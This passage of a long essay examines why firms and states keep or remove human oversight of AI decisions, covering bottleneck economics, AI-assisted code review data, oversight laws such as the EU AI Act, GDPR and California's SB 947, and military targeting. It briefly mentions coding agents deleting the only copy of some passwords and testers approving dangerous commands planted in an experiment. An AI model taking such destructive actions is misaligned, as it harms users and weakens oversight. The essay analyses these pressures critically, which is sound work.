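| 1,000 times | 5.0 times | 201 times | 48 times | 21 times |

When the model is twice as fast, a firm gains almost nothing by removing a person who takes up 2 per cent of the time. When it is a thousand times as fast, the same person makes the job take 21 times as long as it would without them, even though they work as well as before. A firm could therefore be right to keep someone one year and have a strong reason to remove them a few years later.

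One person running several agents at once still faces the limit. If each job still takes a fifth of the time she used to spend on it, she can finish at most five times as many jobs as before. A company can finish more jobs by hiring more people to make the decisions, but that doesn't make any single job faster. It can also lower h by asking people about fewer, larger decisions, such as whole plans.

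AI first sped up the writing and testing of code, which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts at 25 to 35 per cent of the work of making software. The rest is review, working out what the software should do, debugging, meetings and documentation. If AI sped up only writing and testing, even an infinitely fast model would make the whole process only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

### Advice against action

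Karnofsky hoped in 2012 that people could use AI for advice and still make the decisions themselves. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI which only advises will lose to AI which acts, partly because waiting for a person slows a system down. His example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, even a perfect model can only double the system's speed, and a rival that has removed the person will be far ahead. As models improve, he expects firms to accept a replacement that is worse than the person in many ways as long as it is much faster or cheaper. He adds that people want results more than advice; someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive.

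His other argument is that AI that can act will also become more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments, look things up and spend more computation on the hard parts of a problem. It can also just give advice, so in principle it should never do worse than an adviser and should do better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The coding agents that deleted the only copy of some passwords while tidying a folder had not learned this.

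Most of the actions on his list also don't require anyone to give up a decision that matters to them. An agent can search the web and run calculations and still ask the shop owner before it pays a supplier. His argument about intelligence is therefore a good reason to give models tools, but a much weaker reason to stop asking people for approval. The case for removing the person depends mostly on speed and cost.

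Grace doubts that the gap between the two arrangements will be large, because an AI agent has to compete with people who have the latest tools. An agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who could use an image generator. She does grant agents some advantages:

- It may be impossible to train a tool that is equally capable without producing an agent.
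- An agent can take the final goal into account at every step, which a set of separate tools can't.
- Using an ability of one's own is smoother than picking up a tool.

Grace thinks the last of these matters mainly for small, quick tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but is probably no better at large financial decisions, because anyone can use a calculator for those. She therefore imagines agents doing better where a situation changes quickly, and people with tools doing most of the large one-off tasks, such as advanced science.

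This fits the formula if the large tasks are slow for reasons other than thinking. When a laboratory has to wait three months for cells to grow, a faster model hardly speeds up the project, so s stays low and the lab gains little by removing the person. It fits AI research less well, because many of the experiments are computations that agents can launch and monitor.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman defend the human role on different grounds. They compare a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be much better than unaided human ones, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one. Their reason is that events further ahead are harder to predict, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than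 a rule of thumb, as with the weather. Extra intelligence therefore helps less with long-range strategy than with engineering.

They support this with Swedish army test scores. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about machines, since it compares people with other people and the machine in question would be far outside the human range. One reader also objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that works. A firm whose strategy is no cleverer than its rival's could still win by revising it daily while the rival's board meets monthly.

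Evidence about current agents supports their conclusion for a different reason. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents work best in fields such as software, where a program can check the output. They struggle most in fields such as law, where checking requires a qualified practitioner, and in long-range planning, where nobody has a correct answer to compare a plan with and early errors compound. They struggle mainly because they get too little feedback in training. Better training methods might reduce this problem, but they wouldn't make the distant future predictable.

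Barak and Edelman don't claim that people will keep making everyday decisions, and their short-term systems include software that drives cars and trades shares. By their argument, the owner of the bicycle shop would decide whether to run a workshop or a website, and the agent would decide nearly everything else. She had roughly that arrangement by week six.

### Chess teams and trading firms

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working as teams. According to the business news site Verdict, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each side is a person and a program, after he lost to the computer Deep Blue. Gwern describes how the person's part changed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to programs and won by choosing well among the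 moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as a slip of the mouse. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

Barak and Edelman similarly write that human-AI chess teams consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, and the jump in playing strength that followed. They presume that the human player would now be superfluous, though the lack of tournaments could also mean that people lost interest.

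The ratings make their explanation plausible. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached and more than 3600 for the best programs. If the two scales are comparable, the standard rating formula implies that the highest-rated person would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against such a program. A partner that much weaker can rarely improve on the program's move but can still make a mistake entering it. Similarly, the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

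Chess probably makes people seem more dispensable than they are elsewhere, because its rules define winning. In a bicycle shop, someone has to decide whether the aim is to make money or to mend bicycles. Still, chess players remained useful longest in preparation, when no clock was running, which suggests that time pressure helps push people out of decisions.

Trading depends even more on speed. In 2012, faulty software cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern isn't surprised, because a profitable high-frequency firm can't keep many people in its loops, and the few it has struggle to find the problem before the losses mount. A person could not usefully approve each trade, because the price would have changed before she finished reading. She can still choose the strategy beforehand and set a loss at which the software must stop.

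Gwern extends the argument to aviation, where human error now causes most accidents. He thinks it isn't clear that a human pilot makes a flight safer. Accident statistics can't show whether one does, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

### Code that fewer people read

Software companies provide the best recent evidence of what happens when one step speeds up and the next one doesn't. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers to study the results.

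The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI itself probably had a smaller effect. After allowing for company-wide changes, the researchers estimate that it made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. Reviewing changed much more than developers' output did.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
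|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number a person looked at rose from about 89 to about 211, but the number nobody looked at rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

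The reviews also got thinner. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. A good change may need no comment, but the rise in silent approvals without a rise in comments suggests that reviewers were giving each change less attention.

The company kept moving work away from people because careful review stayed slow. For the slowest tenth of changes, the wait from first draft to completion rose to at least 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. But for changes on which a reviewer commented, the same measure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company got faster by letting more changes skip careful review.

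The visible quality of the code didn't suffer. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, in which case dropping it was sensible, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on it, so the researchers treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

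AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of releases by only 30 per cent.

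The contrast between 180 and 30 per cent is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the newest and most independent agents, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140 per cent, still far more than 30.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, written σ, of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. Suppose the supply of code becomes unlimited while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of that stage can then rise to at most

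(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

times its old level, where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the supply of code rises by 1 per cent. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.8, the limit is about 1.7 times. This is much lower than the fivefold limit for a person who takes a fifth of the time, because that calculation lets her spend the time she saves on making more decisions. In the model, the limit disappears only if machines take over the later stages too, so a company that has already automated its coding has most to gain by automating review.

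The researchers inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of results, without observing people holding up the work. Some of the shortfall may have another cause. More new apps have appeared in the main app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. Either the additional apps are poor or customers take time to find them, and removing every reviewer wouldn't help with either problem.

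### The price of a mistake

Speed is only one side of the decision to keep a person. The other is what their mistakes and the model's mistakes cost. Let m be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, c the chance that the person catches a wrong one, L the loss if it goes through, and D the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay and any good actions the person wrongly refuses. Review is worthwhile if

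m × c × L > D.

Suppose one in a hundred of the agent's payments to suppliers is wrong, the shop owner catches half of the wrong ones when she checks, and each one she misses costs her £500. Checking a payment then saves her £2.50 on average, which is worth a minute of her time. If one in fifty edits to her product pages is wrong, she again catches half by checking, and a bad edit she misses costs her £2 before she notices and undoes it, then checking an edit saves her 2 pence on average.

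Competition and better models change most of these quantities in the machine's favour. As models get faster, a delay holds up more work, so D rises. As they get more accurate, m falls. If the number of actions grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers become less careful and c falls. Only L can easily change in the person's favour, and it grows when agents get access to money, customer records or live systems.

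Trust also affects the calculation, because an owner who doesn't know how often the agent is wrong has to allow for frequent mistakes. Grace argues that this puts AI systems at a serious disadvantage as employees, since even one that behaves perfectly is less useful if nobody can verify that it will. She thinks employers may therefore prefer people with tools where agents are only slightly better and trust matters. The American banks that tightened the limits on their agents gave up some speed for caution, but people weren't necessarily making more of the decisions.

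Gwern accepts that unusual situations, regulation, and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to remain. Whether that pressure pushes people out of decisions depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Liability for harm gives a shop owner more reason to review her agent's work carefully. If the agent sends customers' addresses to a stranger, she may have to compensate them, though she has less reason to check if they are unlikely to find out.

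Liability can also lead companies to keep a person only to take the blame. A company that needs someone to answer for each decision can have an employee approve everything within seconds. This costs little and satisfies anyone who asks whether a person approved, but the employee isn't really making the decisions, and c is close to zero.

OpenAI accepted a delay when it restricted Astra because the possible harm was large, hard to estimate in advance and hard to undo. But it gave up little speed. Researchers turned to other models, so the total computing power for their experiments fell by only about 2 per cent, judging by OpenAI's figures.

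A restriction on one model is easier for a company to bear than a halt to all its research, and easier to enforce than an agreement among competitors, because the company can give orders to its own staff. A laboratory that slows down alone also risks losing ground to those that don't, so its willingness to continue probably depends on how large its lead is and on whether others do the same. (In war, where a slower decision can cost lives on one's own side, this pressure is stronger still.)

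The conditions for keeping a person therefore vary from one decision to the next, even within the bicycle shop.

| Decision | Cost of waiting for the owner | Cost of a mistake | Who will probably decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the rival's prices at night | High, if customers compare prices | Small for each sale, but it adds up | The agent, within limits she sets |
| Editing product pages | Low, but there are many edits | Small, and she can undo it | The agent |
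| Paying a new supplier | Low | Large, and hard to recover | The owner |
| Letting the mechanic go | Almost none | Large, and probably permanent | The owner |

The owner can keep the decision about the mechanic even if the rival shop has removed people from all of its decisions. She makes such decisions perhaps once every few years, so taking a week to think hardly slows the business. She also knows things about the mechanic that the agent doesn't. She can't approve each price change at night without losing sales to the rival, but she can set a minimum price for inner tubes that the agent must follow.

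## Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions

The bicycle shop owner can take a week to decide whether to let her mechanic go, but an employer that dismisses people every month has more reason to hurry and may leave most of the decision to software. Several laws require a person to take part in such decisions. They differ in whom they bind, when they apply and how much the person must do.

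Suppose a distribution company buys software that scores its warehouse workers on attendance and items scanned per hour. The software recommends dismissing a packer whose scan rate has fallen by a third. A manager looks at the screen for ten seconds and clicks "confirm". The packer had spent three weeks training new colleagues, which the software doesn't record.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that employers use to decide on dismissals. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes this year's amendments, requires the provider (the company that makes the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in safeguards, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five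 things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What the warehouse manager would need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | To know that the score ignores work nobody scans |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | A reminder that a recommendation on a screen is easy to accept |
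| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | To know whether a low score means slow work or missing data |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to reject the recommendation, and the authority to do so |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure | A way to suspend the scoring if the whole warehouse's figures look wrong |

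All five clauses concern what the overseer can do, and none requires him to do it. Software with a good manual, a warning about over-reliance and a "reject" button might well comply even if every manager spent only ten seconds on each decision. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, could have rejected them all. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

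Clause (b) is unusual because it writes a psychological bias, automation bias, into law. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The manager may be taking ten seconds because his employer gave him sixty recommendations to clear before lunch, and a warning from the software company won't change that.

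Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them, and tell individuals when the system helps to make decisions about them. If "support" includes enough time, the ten seconds would count against the employer. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

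None of these duties applies to the company yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for employment and the Act's other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Commission had found that technical standards were missing and that countries were late in appointing enforcement authorities.

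### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has covered cases like the packer's since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree, as dismissal does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

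The word "solely" is hard to apply here because the manager did click. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't qualify.

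In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it described its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it merely produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court saw that this would leave her without an explanation of the score, because the bank that owed her one wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it.

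This matters whenever a model recommends and a person signs, because the signature is no longer enough to establish who decided. If the warehouse managers nearly always follow the scores, the software may have made the decision before the manager looked at the screen. But the Court didn't say how strongly someone has to draw on a score, and a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous here as it is with permission prompts. The packer's case also differs from SCHUFA's if the software company only processes data on the employer's instructions, because the employer would then be responsible for the score.

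The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22, in a separate part of the same Omnibus package. The changes were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case.

### Britain after 2025

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but later loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The general prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An organisation can automate other significant decisions as long as it tells people about the decisions and lets them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

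The Act does say more clearly than the EU's text what counts as automated. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. So Britain has a clearer test with milder consequences. A token click doesn't make the dismissal unlawful under data protection law, but it does entitle the packer to have a person look at it again. (Ordinary employment law, under which a tribunal can ask whether the employer acted reasonably, may well be more use to him.)

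### California and Illinois

The United States has no general federal law requiring human oversight of automated decisions, so the rules depend on the state. California's SB 947 has the strictest rules on dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily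 on the system, and the notice must include a human contact. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

This is more demanding than requiring a click because the law specifies what the reviewer has to work with and puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that it used such a system. If the case reached the Labor Commissioner, the warehouse company would need to show that somebody had checked.

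The wording also leaves a gap because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. A manager could corroborate the score by confirming from the scanning records that the packer's rate fell, without learning about the three weeks of training. A manager who asked the shift supervisor would find out immediately, but the law lists such sources only as possibilities.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120, so the penalty alone makes the review worthwhile only if the chance of being caught without one is above about one in four. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes the deterrent larger. But the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, while earlier versions, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

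Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting, according to HR Dive, that it would impose notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and protected independent contractors. The new law probably wouldn't cover software that gives a packer the worst shifts until he resigns.

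Other Californian rules partly fill this gap. State regulations against discrimination by automated employment systems have applied since October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). Regulations from the state's privacy agency, which larger businesses must follow from January 2027, define human involvement more exactly than any other rule here. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no such person is involved, the business must give people notice, information and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal.

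Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as dismissal, but the state doesn't require a human reviewer.

### The ten-second dismissal under each rule

| Rule | When it covers the packer | What the ten seconds would suggest | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 | The employer may have given the manager too little training or time | The software company complies if the manager could have refused; the employer may not |
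| GDPR, Article 22 | Now | Nobody really decided | Unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, which is hard to argue for a dismissal |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Now | The same | Lawful with safeguards, including a human review if he asks for one |
| California, SB 947 | From July 2027 | Nobody corroborated the score | Unlawful unless the employer can prove that somebody did |
| Illinois | Now | Nothing | Lawful if the employer gave notice and the system didn't discriminate |

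No rule sets a minimum time for human review, and it would be a mistake to add one. A manager who has worked beside a packer for two years might need only ten seconds to accept or reject the software's recommendation about them, while another might spend twenty minutes rereading the software's summary and learn nothing new. The reviewer's knowledge and sources are better evidence of meaningful review than the time taken, and only the Californian rules and the European guidance come close to addressing them.

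### Whether overseers correct biased advice

Legislators assume that a competent overseer will catch at least some of the machine's mistakes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this assumption with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its recommendations as those advised by a system programmed to be fair. Those interviewed put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

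In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time, whichever group the bias favoured.

These were simulated decisions about invented applicants, and participants knew little about them beyond what the researchers showed them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a different result from real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a computer's risk score for each family. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require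 a supervisor's approval.

The hotline staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. The warehouse manager would be in a similar position if he worked on the warehouse floor, but probably not if he sat in head office with a list of names.

Awareness may also help. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no general tendency to trust an algorithm's advice over a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. This pattern did not appear in the last experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.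 This gives some support to clause (b) of Article 14, though a national scandal is a much stronger reminder than written guidance.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He also concluded that, by promising oversight, the policies legitimise systems that governments might otherwise have had to reject. For example, an agency can answer doubts about a faulty risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

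Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that it suits the decision and, with evidence from tests, that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. Testing the oversight of the warehouse software would mean planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, as in Anthropic's experiment. The requirement to justify the algorithm and its oversight would transfer easily to private employers, but public review wouldn't, because a company has no voters.

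The overseer may need protection too. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a valve had stuck open and the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

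The packer's manager could easily end up in this position. If the dismissal turns out to be unlawful, the software company can point out that the manager had a "reject" button, and the employer can point to a policy that told him to use his judgement. The GDPR, Article 26 and SB 947 protect him in part by putting legal responsibility on organisations, but they don't stop the employer from disciplining him afterwards.

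### The case for keeping the rules

Supporters can defend these laws without claiming that overseers are reliable. Competition pushes employers to remove the person, and a legal requirement at least keeps someone in the process whom a court can question. MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, as saying it would ensure that businesses don't "rely entirely on robo bosses". The AI Act also doesn't depend on oversight alone, because Article 14 treats it mainly as a remedy for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, have been applied.

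A better reply to the critics is the right to contest a decision, which their evidence hardly addresses. The experiments tested reviewers who had little to gain from finding a mistake. The packer has a strong reason to find one, and he knows about the three weeks of training. Under SB 947 he could ask for a description of his data, see that the three weeks look like idleness, and explain the mistake to a person named on the notice. Britain's version also relies mostly on this right. The right has obvious weaknesses, because he can use it only after he has lost his job, many people won't use it, and the second reviewer may defer to the first. But it brings in information that the software lacked, which is also what made the hotline staff useful.

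Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to Article 14, which relies on the overseer to notice errors unprompted, than to the rules that let the affected person start the review. The criticism would be weaker if regulators required evidence that overseers do notice errors, and the Act's missing technical standards could still include that requirement.

### People who direct their own agents

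Nearly all these rules protect people from decisions that organisations make about them. They do little to protect or restrict a person who uses a general-purpose agent for their own ends. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. Singapore's framework for AI agents is broader and recommends that organisations require human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it is guidance, not law.

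The bicycle shop owner's agent edits web pages, sends newsletters and changes prices, none of which is high-risk. She can leave it in auto mode every night without breaking any of these rules, although privacy law still governs what it does with her customers' addresses. That changes if she asks it whether to let the mechanic go, though she would probably make that decision herself. In the EU, high-risk status depends on how a system is used, so an owner who set up a general-purpose agent to decide on dismissals might take on a provider's duties for giving it a high-risk purpose. Article 22 would apply if she merely passed on the agent's answer. In California, SB 947 would apply too, since according to CDF Labor Law it covers employers of any size.

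Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions mostly don't cover a man who asks his model each morning what to do about his job, his savings and his family. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, which the German engineering association VDE quotes in its guide, excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal use either. He also formally makes every decision himself, so nobody else has made a decision about him. The closest protection is the AI Act's ban on systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban binds the companies and has applied since February 2025, but it would be hard to use against a model that only gave him agreeable advice he had asked for.

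## Human control over weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems built only for military use, so an officer who approves an air strike has fewer AI rules to follow than a manager who dismisses a packer. The officer must still obey the law of war (international humanitarian law), which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. But that law predates software that finds targets, and states have argued for more than ten years about how much of the decision a person must make.

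### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, when Article 36, a British campaign group, argued that people should exercise it over every individual attack. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group, listed its requirements: predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a person who can judge and intervene in time, and someone to hold accountable. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, calls the user's working understanding of the system a key component of such control in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). States have never agreed on a definition.

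The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgement doesn't require controlling the weapon by hand. The directive allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them, though people often assume it requires a human in the loop. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

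In a third version, the *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It is a draft by the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

| Moment | Meaningful human control (campaigners) | Directive 3000.09 | Experts' draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
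| Design | Predictable technology that its users understand | Realistic tests and trained operators | The same, plus steps against automation bias |
| Target selection | Someone knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge this attack | A commander decides when, where and how to use the weapon, which may pick the individual targets | Limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements |
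| Firing | Someone can intervene in time | No approval needed, but a weapon that can't keep to its commander's intended time and area must stop or ask | Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables itself |

None of the three necessarily requires a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a weapon to attack warships for one hour in an otherwise empty stretch of sea may control the result better than an officer who approves sixty strikes from a screen.

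### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose an army is looking for mobile rocket launchers that the enemy hides among ordinary lorries.

| Step | What the software does | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers images from drones and satellites | Where to look, and for how long |
| Recognition | Scores each vehicle for its likeness to a launcher | The training examples, and the score that counts as a match |
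| Listing | Ranks the matches and adds their locations | The length of the list, and which places are off limits |
| Approval | Shows an image and a recommendation | Refuse, wait, ask for more evidence or choose a smaller weapon |
| Strike | Guides the weapon | Call it off, if the weapon and the radio link allow |
| Assessment | Compares images from before and after | Whether the army finds out that it hit a lorry |

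The score at which the software flags a vehicle as a target can matter more than the officers' approval, which gets most of the public attention. Suppose the drones see 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. With a low passing score, the software flags 90 of the launchers and 2 per cent of the other vehicles, so 198 of the 288 targets on its list are wrong. If the approving officers catch half of these mistakes, 99 harmless vehicles remain on the list. With a stricter score, the software might flag only 70 launchers and 0.2 per cent of the other vehicles, so about 20 of the 90 targets would be wrong before any officer looked at them.

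These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common whenever real targets are rare. Whoever sets the passing score trades off missed launchers against dead lorry drivers, perhaps months before the battle and without thinking of it as a decision about whom to kill. The approving officer can't easily correct a badly set score, because he sees one vehicle at a time and the evidence the software selected.

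### What is known about approvals in war

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

The evidence about approval times is more disputed. In April 2024 the news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023, and that the army knew that about 10 per cent of the marks were mistakes. They also said that officers spent around 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

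The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides accept that the system existed and that analysts consulted it, but the figures and the claims about the quality of the review come only from the officers.

If the officers are right, what they checked matters more than how long they took, as with the packer's manager. The tenth who were wrongly marked were presumably mostly men too, so confirming that a target was male would seldom expose a mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names this way in about 26 eight-hour days.

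Reporting on the wars of 2026 is less specific. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) describes alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (AP, 2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to choose their own targets have been used in a few places but not widely. Neither report gives approval times or numbers of targets.

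### The case for machine speed

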